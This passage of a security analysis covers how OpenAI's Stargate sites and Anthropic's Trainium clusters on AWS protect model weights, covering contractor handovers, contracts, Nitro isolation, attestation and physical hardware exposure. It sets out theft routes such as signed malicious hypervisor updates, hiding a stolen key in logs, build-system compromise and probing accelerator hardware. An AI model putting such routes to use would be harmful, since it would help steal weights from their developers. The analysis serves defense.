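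### Where a duty can fall between companies

At Abilene, computers were running while construction continued. The first two buildings went live in September 2025, six months after Crusoe started on another six. By September 2026 Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight, according to Baxtel's directory listing *OpenAI*, and Crusoe expected to finish the rest by the end of the year. So for more than a year, some buildings needed strict access rules while thousands of people came and went next door.

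Oracle itself treats this period as risky. In *Physical Security Operations Manager* (2026), an ad for a post at Abilene, it attributes "elevated risk and high alarm volume" to temporary systems and frequent handoffs, and warns that without central leadership "accountability gaps may persist." Although a job ad has to make the job sound important, these problems are specific, and Oracle had been running part of the campus for eight months when it posted the ad.

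Too many false alarms make a site less secure. If the doors in an unfinished building set off 300 false alarms a night, guards will soon stop walking to each one, and an alarm set off by an intruder will look like the others. The company that monitors the alarms has to work with these faults until the company that installs the doors fixes them.

The handover of each building works roughly as follows. Crusoe's *Security Program Manager*, which covers all of Crusoe's construction projects, describes a manager who takes fences, gates, cameras and badge readers from design through installation and testing to the "transition to operations." On the other side, Oracle's director of security systems leads acceptance testing and the turnover to the operating team. The two companies' duties meet on paper, but several things can still go wrong:

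- Construction badges may keep working after the workers have left.
- Crews may take down temporary cameras or fences before the permanent ones work.
- An installer's password may stay on a door controller that Oracle now depends on.
- The builder's drawings may leave out a late change, such as an extra cable route or an unlisted door.

Acceptance tests would catch some of these mistakes. They would probably miss deliberate sabotage, because an engineer who checks that a camera records properly has no reason to check what else it transmits. Finding a hidden device takes a different kind of inspection, by someone who assumes that a builder might be hostile. The vetting rules in the draft SL5 standard are meant to reduce the risk of sabotage before anyone starts work.

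Outside firms add more handovers between companies. Salute advertised for unarmed guards, under the title *Data Center Construction Security Officer*, to patrol a construction site in Abilene, control its gates and keep the access log. Overwatch Mission Critical advertised for a *Security Construction Manager* to oversee the installation of badge and camera systems at a data center that was already running. The second ad lists the job under Abilene and names Lenel and Milestone products, which Oracle also uses. Neither ad names the client, so these firms may have worked on another project in the area. But the ads suggest that people outside Oracle and Crusoe handle the equipment meant to keep intruders out.

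Work continues to pass between companies after construction ends. According to Oracle, its electrical manager at Abilene is responsible for the performance of outside vendors. Oracle's *Facility Operations Center Network Engineer* (2025) describes an engineer who monitors the building controls and resolves faults with vendors. Crusoe has advertised for a construction manager at Abilene to carry out changes that tenants request, so the landlord's crews may return to buildings already full of servers.

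Attackers can also get into a network through a maintenance contractor. In 2013, thieves used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor to break into the US retailer Target and take customers' card numbers. A well-designed cluster keeps its building controls on a separate network. Oracle and its tenant both need to check that the networks stay separate, since a contractor who adds a remote connection to fix a cooling pump may tell only one of them, or neither.

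These rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. When cooling fails, the operator wants a repair crew inside within minutes, but checking everyone's identity takes time. An attacker could cause the fault and then arrive with the crew. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether to shut down the machines or relax the rules. The operator and the tenant may disagree, because an outage costs the operator money, while relaxing the rules could let someone steal the tenant's model weights.

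### Microsoft next door

Crusoe (2026) announced in March that it would build two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft in Abilene, next to the existing campus. OpenAI had dropped its own plans to expand there. The project will make Microsoft and OpenAI neighbors on what *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) described as the same tract of land. At the time, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and also competed with it.

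The two projects are close together. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus* gives the Microsoft site the same street address as the Stargate buildings. The first Stargate building is closer to one of Microsoft's buildings (0.83 miles) than to the eighth Stargate building (0.96 miles), according to Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate*.

Crusoe calls the Microsoft project a new, dedicated campus with its own power plant, which suggests some separation, but doesn't say whether the two campuses share a fence, a gate or a guard force. Microsoft's arrival changes little for OpenAI if the gates and guards are separate. If the campuses share an outer gate, the guards there have to admit Microsoft's staff, suppliers and builders, and only the inner fences and building doors can keep those people away from OpenAI's machines.

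The many workers constructing Microsoft's buildings are a bigger theft concern than Microsoft itself, which would have a lot to lose if it were caught. Crusoe was clearing land for those buildings in March 2026 and expects to power up the first one in mid-2027. Construction crews will therefore be near OpenAI's cluster for months after Crusoe finishes the last Stargate building, and Crusoe may move contractors from one project to the other.

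### New Mexico and Abu Dhabi

The Stargate site in New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, has the same operator as Abilene but a different developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of Blue Owl is responsible for construction. The subsidiary is probably Stack Infrastructure, because Baxtel files news of the project under that name and Blue Owl bought Stack's owner. Blue Owl is a financial partner at Abilene, but in New Mexico its subsidiary decides who works on the site. A tenant that had vetted Blue Owl as an investor at Abilene would therefore have to vet it again as a builder in New Mexico.

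The New Mexico project also shows who contracts with whom. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which lets a company delay its obligations because of events outside its control. The site's energy supply had problems, and Oracle wanted to be able to postpone its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target. Wheatley describes this as a matter between Oracle and the Blue Owl subsidiary. OpenAI, which will use the site, was not a party to the notice.

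Payment terms like these affect security indirectly, because a developer that is paid only when the site is running has a reason to hurry, and a careful search for hidden devices slows it down. Oracle does have people who check the work before it accepts a building. Its ad for a *Senior Data Center Commissioning Engineer I* in the El Paso and Las Cruces area, near the site, covers testing, turnover and acceptance. The job is to make sure that power, cooling and safety systems are reliable.

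OpenAI still has time to ask for more security measures in New Mexico, where the contractors, Clayco and Kiewit, completed the first building's steel frame only in October 2026. OpenAI and Oracle can agree on who vets the crews and who inspects the cable routes before the walls are closed. It is too late to do this for most of the buildings at Abilene.

Stargate UAE differs more, because G42, an Emirati technology company close to the host government, leads it. G42's chair and controlling shareholder, Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, as DCD notes. The site in Abu Dhabi could grow to five gigawatts, and OpenAI's partners there include Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. In May 2025 the partners announced that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Ghaffary and colleagues reported that Stargate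 LLC would not own the cluster, though OpenAI would be a customer.

| Role | Abilene | New Mexico | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Crusoe, with DPR | Blue Owl subsidiary, with Clayco and Kiewit | G42 |
| Landlord | Lancium for the land, Crusoe's venture for the buildings | Blue Owl subsidiary (inferred) | G42 or a related company (inferred) |
| Operator | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle |
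| Owner of the chips | Oracle (likely) | Oracle | Unclear |
| End user | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI has a share in operating Stargate UAE, so in that respect the site looks safer than Abilene in the table, but a host government has powers that no private landlord has. It can order a local company to open a door, question a local technician, or demand records from a guard firm, and it can forbid them to tell the tenant. RAND counts legal cover among a state attacker's resources, and a government always has it on its own territory.

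The same is true of the US government at Abilene. But OpenAI is already subject to US law, so a site in Texas doesn't add another government that can compel someone near its weights.

G42 also has strong reasons to behave well. It depends on American chips and partners, and it could lose both over a theft. The Emirati government can buy access to OpenAI's models like any other customer, which may be most of what it wants. OpenAI could also keep unreleased models off the site so that a thief would gain less. The government would still have its legal powers, so the risk depends a great deal on which weights OpenAI sends there.

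Abu Dhabi has a stake in the American sites as well. MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoun chairs, was due to put $7 billion into Stargate, according to Ghaffary and colleagues. Such an investment does not normally give the investor access to a data hall, and the reported arrangements give MGX no job at Abilene.

### What OpenAI can require through Oracle

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. At Abilene, OpenAI has a contract with Oracle, Oracle leases the buildings from Crusoe, Crusoe hires DPR, and subcontractors work under DPR. If a subcontractor leaves a gate open, OpenAI can complain to Oracle, Oracle can hold Crusoe to the lease, and Crusoe can take it up with DPR. OpenAI usually can't enforce the lease directly unless the lease gives it that right.

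OpenAI has a similar arrangement near Dallas. Core Scientific is refurbishing a former Bitcoin-mining site there and leases it to CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI. "Our interactions are with CoreWeave," OpenAI's Keith Heyde told DCD. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI leases a campus in Ohio directly from SB Energy, without an intermediary like CoreWeave.

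A tenant without a direct lease can still ask its operator for many contractual rights. Audit rights matter most, because the tenant can't enforce rules without checking compliance. Useful rights would let OpenAI review badge records and camera footage, examine how Oracle's engineers used the control plane, and visit without notice. But Oracle can only grant access it has itself, so if its lease doesn't let it inspect Crusoe's hiring records, OpenAI can't get them through Oracle.

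Cloud companies often offer customers an auditor's report in place of an inspection. Oracle's ads mention SOC 2, a common type of audit in which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls. The audited company may leave a supplier's controls out of the audit and note that it relies on them, which auditors call the carve-out method. If Oracle treated Crusoe, its landlord, that way, OpenAI could get a clean report on Oracle that didn't cover Crusoe's gates or crews.

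OpenAI can also ask Oracle to accept a flow-down clause, which obliges a company to put the same requirements into its own contracts with suppliers. OpenAI might require background checks on anyone who enters a live building, and that any lost badge be reported within 24 hours. Each company in the chain would pass these rules to the next, and the last would have to follow them. A developer would need something like this to meet RAND's SL3 rule on suppliers.

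The timing at Abilene made it harder for OpenAI to influence the security terms. In 2024, Oracle was arranging to lease part of the site and discussing the capacity with Elon Musk's company xAI before OpenAI took it. The first lease may therefore predate OpenAI's involvement, and its security terms may reflect the needs of an ordinary cloud company. OpenAI had a better opportunity to influence the terms when the project grew from 200 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, because Oracle and Crusoe had to agree on six more buildings.

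A tenant can bypass the chain of contracts by signing a short separate agreement with the landlord. The landlord could promise to tell OpenAI about any break-in, let OpenAI's inspectors in, and give OpenAI notice before selling the building. Lenders often insist on such direct agreements in large construction projects, so the idea should be familiar to Crusoe and JPMorgan.

Having its own staff on site might improve OpenAI's security more than any of these clauses. Heyde told DCD that his team visited Abilene regularly before the first buildings opened, mostly to see whether the racks were ready. A permanent security team could accompany Oracle's technicians into the halls, or hold one of two badges needed to open a door, so that a spy would have to recruit people at both companies.

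The cost of escorting technicians looks manageable. If a cluster has 400,000 chips and one in 20 needs a visit each year, technicians would make about 55 visits a day. At half an hour each, four escorts working eight-hour shifts could cover them, and even ten times as many visits would take only about 35 escorts a day. Finding escorts who know enough about servers to notice when a technician does something wrong is harder.

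Contract terms that let OpenAI act before a breach, such as the right to refuse a particular contractor or to stop work in a data hall, are more useful to it than compensation afterwards. A contract can make Oracle pay for a breach, usually up to a limit, but money can't recover weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI should have some bargaining power, because few customers are as large. In September 2025 it expanded its contract with Oracle to $300 billion over five years, including 4.5 gigawatts beyond the original site.

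The public terms mostly cover money, capacity and time, but the length of the contracts also affects security. Oracle has the Abilene site for 15 years, while its contract with OpenAI reportedly lasts five. If OpenAI doesn't renew, Oracle could put another customer in the same buildings, and perhaps on the same machines, for up to ten years. The contract needs to specify who wipes or destroys the drives, who checks the firmware, and whether OpenAI's staff may watch.

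## How AWS's Nitro design keeps its operators out of Trainium servers

OpenAI depends largely on contracts and supervision to limit what Oracle's staff can reach at Abilene. At Project Rainier, Anthropic can also depend on the design of the servers, which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, builds around the Nitro System. Nitro is a set of cards, chips and software meant partly to keep AWS's own staff away from customers' data. According to AWS (2024), it underlies every EC2 machine launched since the beginning of 2018. AWS calls the physical server a host and the machine a customer rents on it an instance.

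### What AWS claims

AWS claims that there is no way for any person or system to log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory, or read customer data on encrypted storage. Even the most privileged staff who maintain a server can only send it a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS's claim also covers data that customers send to an AI chip, but not data on unencrypted network drives, which customers can still create.

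The design makes repairs harder. When a rare fault appears on a live server, AWS's engineers cannot log in to study it, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. I find AWS's claim that the design keeps its operators out more believable because few companies would accept this difficulty just to appear secure.

But the claim covers only the tools AWS's staff have today, and AWS as a company could build new ones. AWS writes and signs the software inside Nitro and can replace it while customers' programs are running, so it could write a version that copies an instance's memory. AWS's marketing sometimes claims more than its technical description does. In April 2024, for example, AWS wrote that "nobody, including anyone in AWS, can access your workloads or data."

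AWS has also put the restrictions on operator access into its Service Terms, the standard contract for its cloud. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president, calls these restrictions legally binding. Because the contract binds the company itself, it covers some of what the technical claim leaves out. For example, AWS would presumably break its own terms if it built a tool to read Anthropic's weights. But Anthropic would have to discover the breach before it could enforce the terms, and it can't see what the Nitro software is doing.

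### The parts of a Nitro server

On a traditional cloud server, a large program called a hypervisor divides the machine among customers and also handles networking, storage and monitoring. AWS moved most of these jobs onto Nitro Cards, small separate computers inside the server's case. As AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains, everything that enters or leaves the server passes through these cards. They encrypt stored data and the traffic between servers that have recent cards. The unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS's operators nor the customer's programs can read them.

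The Nitro cards do the encryption, so they receive the data unencrypted. A developer that doesn't want to rely on the cards has to encrypt its weights inside the instance before sending them anywhere.

One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server. It keeps the firmware for the whole machine on an encrypted drive. Every start goes through a process called secure boot:

1. Permanent code in the Controller's chip checks the first piece of firmware, and the checks continue from there through the later pieces.
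2. If nothing has changed, a security chip called a TPM unlocks the keys for the next part of the firmware. If something has changed, that part stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
3. The Controller checks the firmware on the main board, where the customer's programs will run.
4. The Nitro Security Chip, which has been holding the main processors in reset, lets them start.

While the server runs, the Security Chip also blocks unauthorized attempts to rewrite the firmware. This makes it much harder for one customer to leave altered firmware behind for the next.

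The Controller then loads the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board, where it divides memory and processors among instances and assigns AI chips to them. The Hypervisor has no networking software, general file system or shell (the text window in which an administrator types commands), so an intruder who got into it would find few of the usual tools. But on most hosts it still keeps instances apart, so a flaw in it could expose their memory.

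AWS's staff and systems can reach a host only through the Controller's administrative interfaces. The Controller verifies who sent each command, checks that they have permission, and logs the command. Each part of the control plane can send only the commands its job requires. Staff use short-lived credentials that work only for particular machines, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect.

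The hypervisor also waits for commands from the Controller, which waits for commands from the control plane, and neither ever opens an outbound connection. Even logs leave the server only when the control plane requests them. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, any attempt by these components to start a connection would indicate a bug or a break-in, so AWS designed EC2 to block it and raise an alarm.

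Bare-metal mode has no hypervisor, so the Controller starts and stops the machine through the Security Chip and a small management processor on the board. The Security Chip still prevents the customer from rewriting firmware, and the Nitro Cards still sit between the server and the network. A bare-metal customer therefore has one fewer AWS program to trust, but still depends on the cards and the Controller.

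### Releasing encrypted weights to a Trainium server

Nitro restricts AWS's staff, but a developer also has to guard against its own administrators and anyone who steals their accounts. The developer could already build an EC2 instance that nobody can log in to. But according to AWS (2025), it had no way to verify that a given instance was set up that way until AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation in September 2025.

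To load a finished model onto a Trainium2 server, Anthropic would use the Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and is also run by AWS.

| Step | What happens | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build the image | The developer packs its operating system, programs and settings into a machine image. The build tool computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image changes. | Its own build staff and its software suppliers, including AWS if it uses Amazon's version of Linux |
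| Encrypt the weights | The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts that key with a master key in KMS. It writes the image's hash into the master key's rules. | AWS for KMS, and its own staff who can edit the rules |
| Start the server | NitroTPM, a security chip simulated by Nitro, measures the software as it loads. | AWS, which supplies NitroTPM |
| Attest | The instance gets a document that lists the measurements and carries Nitro's signature. | AWS, which controls the signing |
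| Check | The instance sends the document to KMS, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved hash. | AWS |
| Release the key | KMS returns the data key in a form that only this instance can decrypt. | AWS |
| Decrypt | The instance decrypts the weights and loads them into the Trainium chips. | Its own programs, and AWS for the host and the chips |

The image should contain no remote-login program, not even a disabled one. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* also recommends read-only storage, a firewall inside the instance, and an approved set of logged commands for tasks staff still need to do. A thief with an administrator's password would then have nothing to log in to. The thief could still try to change the rules in KMS to approve a different image, so the developer should require several people to agree to any change to those rules.

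Nearly every step relies on AWS. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out the same dependence in Nitro Enclaves, an earlier AWS feature that creates sealed compartments inside an instance. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises customers to treat AWS as "a centralized point of trust" when they consider possible attacks. AWS modeled the new attestation document on the one that enclaves use.

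AWS lets a developer replace KMS with its own key service, but the developer then has to write software to read and check the attestation documents. That service would still rely on documents signed by Nitro. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes NitroTPM as a virtual device that Nitro provides, so altered Nitro software could in principle produce a valid document for an instance while secretly reading that instance's data.

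Other forms of confidential computing split this trust between companies. On some instances with AMD processors, for example, the processor encrypts each instance's memory with a separate key, and AMD's signature authenticates the processor. AWS would need AMD's help, or a flaw in AMD's chip, to fake that signature. By contrast, AWS designs both the Trainium chip and the system that protects it.

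Attestation also provides little evidence of what happens after startup. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the measurements reflect the state in which an instance first boots. If an attacker takes over a program an hour later, the instance can still present a valid attestation document. A change that survives a restart would alter the next measurement, but the attacker may have the weights by then.

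This works better for a finished model than for research. Research code changes daily, so the developer has to either approve a new image for each change or let the image load code that the hash doesn't cover. Building images automatically would help, but someone would still have to review the code.

The number of servers is less of a problem. Half a million Trainium2 chips, at 16 per server, need about 31,000 servers. That is too many to inspect by hand, but software can easily check a signed document for each one.

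### What covers Trainium itself

AWS's April 2024 post set three goals for AI servers. AWS operators should have no access to model weights, customers should be able to block their own staff from accessing them, and AWS should encrypt every externally accessible link between AI chips. AWS said Trainium already met the first goal because its servers use Nitro. At the time, Nitro Enclaves worked only on ordinary processors. AWS planned to meet the other two goals on the upcoming Trainium2 by extending its encrypted path into the AI chip.

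The part that releases keys shipped 17 months later, in a different form. William Yap, an AWS product manager, explained the change in a December 2025 talk, according to Kazuya's machine transcript *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AI customers wanted networking, storage and AI chips, which enclaves lacked. An enclave with all of these would look much like an ordinary instance, so AWS brought the enclaves' attestation to ordinary instances instead. Yap said Trainium2 supports NitroTPM, which attestation requires. Anthropic can therefore follow the table's process on Trainium2, although neither company has said whether it does.

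There is less evidence that AWS encrypts the links between the chips. In 2024, AWS said that Trainium2 would offer secure communication between devices, and that the network connecting servers in a cluster always encrypts its traffic. The direct chip-to-chip links within an UltraServer are separate from that network, and some carry data outside a server's case. Yap described the AI chips as inside the instance's protected boundary, but he was explaining what attestation covers and did not discuss encrypting these links. A tenant should ask AWS whether the links are encrypted and whether the measurements include the firmware on the Trainium chips.

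AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) introduced servers with the next chip, Trainium3, in December 2025. AWS's claim about operators covers AI chips on Nitro generally, so it applies to these servers. Arvind, Yap's co-presenter, said that attestation now worked on all of AWS's instance types, which would include Trainium3. This is weaker evidence than Yap's statement, which named Trainium2, and a customer should check AWS's list of instance types that support NitroTPM before relying on attestation for Trainium3.

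A developer also has more hosts to check with Trainium3. AWS builds the largest Trainium3 UltraServer from 36 servers with four chips each, so a cluster of half a million chips would need 125,000 servers, four times as many as with Trainium2. With more servers, there are also more links that run outside a server's case.

### When AWS runs the model itself

Nitro protects whoever rents an instance, and sometimes the renter is another part of AWS. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to models from several developers, including Anthropic, runs those models in its own accounts. Nitro keeps AWS's server technicians out of those instances, but it doesn't automatically keep out the Bedrock staff who administer them.

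AWS used to control staff access mainly with ordinary rules. Staff received the minimum access they needed for a limited time, and AWS logged and audited what they did. This is much weaker than having no mechanism for access at all, since a bribed engineer with the right permission could still get in. In December 2025 AWS described a new system, Mantle, that has no remote-login tools and accepts only signed software updates. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the parts of Mantle that handle model weights also use NitroTPM attestation. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models now run on Mantle.

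Mantle removes a serious weakness, but AWS now fills almost every role in the process. AWS builds the image, runs the key service, and supplies the server that attests to the result. On Rainier, Anthropic can at least decide which image receives the key.

### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to review Nitro's design in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, examined seven claims:

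- No AWS employee has a mechanism for logging in to a host.
- No administrative interface can access customer content on a host.
- No employee has a mechanism for reading customer content on a server's own storage or on encrypted network drives.
- No employee has a mechanism for reading encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- The administrative interfaces always check identity and permission.
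- AWS always logs their use.
- Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group found that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes its finding that, "as a matter of design," there were "no gaps" that would compromise those claims. NCC Group considered what operators, Nitro's developers and other employees could each do. It also reported that the design rules out special software versions for a single instance and emergency procedures for bypassing security.

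The review was much narrower than the list of claims suggests. NCC Group interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, read AWS's documents and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. It ran no hands-on tests and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, EC2's general control services and physical security. Redford and Kuan said they could not confirm that the real system matched its design.

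AWS later wrote that NCC Group had "validated" the design of Nitro. That is accurate, but software with a sound design can still contain mistakes. The review would probably have caught an official back door that many engineers knew about and used, but it was much less likely to catch a secret back door or a programming error.

The review is also more than three years old. It covered Nitro as AWS presented it then, before Trainium2, instance attestation and Mantle. NCC Group gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or AWS's policies, including any forced on AWS.

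### What the Isolation Engine proof adds

AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about one piece of Nitro, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that sits underneath the hypervisor and controls access to each instance's memory. The hypervisor still determines which instances to create and where to put them, but it must go through the engine for any operation that touches their contents. On a host with the engine, a flaw in the rest of the hypervisor should no longer be enough to expose a customer's data.

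AWS used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By the engine's full release in 2026 the total had reached about 330,000. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, they establish the following:

- **Confidentiality:** nobody without authorization can read an instance's private data.
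- **Integrity:** nobody without authorization can change it.
- **Functional correctness:** each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- **No runtime errors:** the code never crashes because of an unexpected value.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

Confidentiality needs a precise definition before anyone can prove it. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with two states of a machine that look identical to an observer. Write *s* ~ *t* if the observer cannot tell states *s* and *t* apart. Suppose the machine takes the same step from each, reaching *s′* and *t′*. The rule is:

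If *s* ~ *t*, then *s′* ~ *t′*.

If two servers differ only in the weights stored in a customer's memory, and the observer can tell them apart after a step but not before it, the step has leaked information about the weights. The proof rules out such leaks for the operations it covers, except for information that the rules allow an instance to release.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported in 2026 that it covered power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines, and some of the handling of memory faults. They had not yet added the code that manages devices on PCI, the standard connection for add-in hardware. AI servers depend on that code more than most servers do because AI chips usually connect to the host through PCI.

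The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described and that the compiler, which turns the engine's source code into a program the processor can run, makes no mistakes. Both are normal assumptions for such proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written about an earlier verified operating-system core, warns that mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would let them judge whether the specification covers what customers care about.

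Trainium2 hosts almost certainly don't have the engine. AWS released it on instances that use Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor, starting with M9g and M9gd, and Trainium2 servers were in use before AWS announced Graviton5. Trainium3 servers are newer, but AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5-based instances and hasn't said that Trainium3 hosts are among them. So the strongest evidence for Nitro's isolation probably doesn't apply to any of Rainier's Trainium2 servers.

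An exclusive cluster would gain less from the engine than a shared one, because much of the engine's value comes from isolating customers who use the same server. The tenant would still benefit because less AWS code would have access to its memory.

### From Nitro to protected weights

To conclude that nobody at AWS can take a developer's weights from a Trainium cluster, one has to accept several premises:

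1. The weights are unencrypted only inside instances that run an approved image, and inside their Trainium chips.
2. The approved image has no login and no flaw that would let an attacker take it over.
3. The key service gives the data key only to those instances.
4. Nitro's design includes no way for staff to read an instance's memory.
5. The software on the hosts follows that design and has no serious flaws.
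6. AWS never replaces it with software that breaks the design.
7. Nobody reads the weights directly from the hardware.

The developer is responsible for the first two premises, which are hard to satisfy during training. The third depends on AWS's key service and on the developer's control over its own rules. The fourth has the best support, from AWS's detailed documentation and NCC Group's review. The fifth has much less support on Trainium hosts, although AWS has proved that the Controller's code for reading network messages is free of memory-safety errors. The seventh depends on how well Trainium servers resist someone who has physical possession of them.

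The difference between AWS's staff and AWS as a company matters most for the sixth premise. AWS updates the Nitro Cards and the hypervisor while instances are running, and customers barely notice. This lets it fix security flaws quickly across a huge number of servers, but it also means that the AWS software underneath an image could change the day after a developer approves the image.

If someone added memory-copying code to the hypervisor and AWS signed the update, the servers would accept it because the signature is genuine. The developer's attestation checks could still pass, since they compare a hash of the developer's image, not of the Nitro software underneath.

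The thief could steal the data key instead of copying the weights from memory. A data key is typically 32 bytes long, and anyone who has it can decrypt a stored copy of the weights. At the 400 kilobytes an hour that one design in the RAND report allows, the key would get out in under a third of a second. The thief would still need the encrypted file, so a developer should restrict copying of that file as strictly as copying of the weights themselves.

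AWS says no single employee can insert malicious code into Nitro software. Redford and Kuan described repeated permission checks and several separate steps between writing a change and installing it. They concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not insert unauthorized functions. AWS also bans special versions for single instances, so malicious code would have to go to many servers, where more people might notice it. AWS's alarms should also go off if Nitro software tries to open an outbound connection.

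These defenses are good against one rogue engineer, but they are weaker against several people working together and don't apply if AWS's leadership approves the change. A careful attacker could write code that does nothing until it runs on Anthropic's servers, then hides the key in logs that the control plane already collects. Part of NCC Group's reasoning was that AWS's employees have no incentive to seek access to customer data, which isn't true of an employee whom a foreign intelligence service pays or threatens.

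A government might order AWS to hand over a customer's weights. Nitro helps AWS resist an order that covers only what it can already retrieve, because AWS can produce encrypted files but has no tool for reading the instance's memory. An order to build such a tool is harder to resist. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI unlocked the phone another way before higher courts could decide whether the government may demand such software.

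AWS's contract would not override a valid order, and secrecy rules might stop AWS from telling the customer about it. A developer that ran its own key service would have some protection, because AWS could not be ordered to release a key it doesn't hold. But AWS could still be ordered to change the Nitro software, which might capture the key inside the instance. The risk is greater where a foreign government has legal power over the provider's local staff and equipment, as at Stargate UAE.

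Attackers could also break into AWS's build system, the computers that turn its source code into signed software. Russian hackers did this to the software company SolarWinds in an operation discovered in 2020. They inserted a back door during the build, and about 18,000 customers installed the resulting update, which had a valid signature. Nobody at SolarWinds had to approve the malicious code, because it never appeared in the source code its engineers normally reviewed.

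AWS's separate checks would make such an attack difficult, and its internal attack exercises regularly test whether staff respond to suspicious use of Nitro's administrative interfaces. However, NCC Group judged the development process from interviews and documents, and nobody outside AWS has publicly tested whether a skilled intruder could get through it. The Isolation Engine proof adds little assurance here because it assumes a correct compiler, which an attacker in the build system might tamper with.

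Outside inspection would catch more if reviewers could build the Nitro software themselves and compare the result with what AWS installs. AWS could also publish the hash of every version and have the hardware sign a report of which version is running, using a key that the Nitro software can't use. A developer could then withhold its weights from any server running an unknown version. The developer would still have to trust AWS's chips, but AWS would find it much harder to secretly change the software for one customer.

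## What physical access to the hardware allows

AWS's Nitro system gives staff no command for reading a customer's memory. Someone who can open the server may not need one, because the weights also exist as electrical signals in its chips, memory modules and cables. Software controls which programs can read those signals, but it has no control over a device wired into the circuit.

Encryption is the main defense against such a device, but it leaves a gap wherever a chip is working on the weights.

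### Where the weights are exposed

An AI server has ordinary processors, which start the machine and manage data, and AI chips (accelerators), which do most of the calculation.

| Place | When weights are there | What confidential computing does |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | While the server loads them from storage | The processor encrypts whatever it writes there |
| Link between processor and accelerator | On the way to the accelerator | Both ends encrypt the traffic |
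| Accelerator memory | As long as the model runs | Hardware blocks outside access, but the weights are unencrypted |
| Links between accelerators | When chips exchange parts of the model or updates to it | Depends on the generation of chip |

Processor memory usually sits on modules that a technician can pull out and replace. Accelerator memory is much harder to reach because it is inside the same sealed package as the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100, that a thief would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Both kinds of memory lose their contents without power, so a thief has to read them while the machine is running or steal a key.

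*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as protected the whole time they are in the accelerator's memory. The hardware does block access by other software, but only the chip's physical packaging protects the weights from someone with a probe.

### How it works on an Nvidia server

Intel and AMD both sell processors that can run confidential virtual machines, using technologies called TDX (Intel) and SEV-SNP (AMD). The processor encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key that the provider's hypervisor never has, as on AWS's AMD instances.

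Nvidia extended this protection to its accelerators, starting with the Hopper generation. As Gu and colleagues stress, the accelerator's protection cannot work without the processor's. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The accelerator checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, then starts in protected mode.
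2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the accelerator.
3. The developer checks signed statements about the processor and the accelerator.
4. If both are valid, the accelerator accepts the developer's programs.
5. The two chips encrypt everything they send each other.

A developer would add a step to protect the weights. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the model is encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after these checks succeed.

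Protected mode also blocks some of the access that maintenance staff normally have. Most servers contain a small management computer that gives technicians remote access to nearly everything in the machine. In protected mode, the accelerator denies that computer access to tenant data and disables its own debugging port.

### Blackwell, Rubin and Trainium

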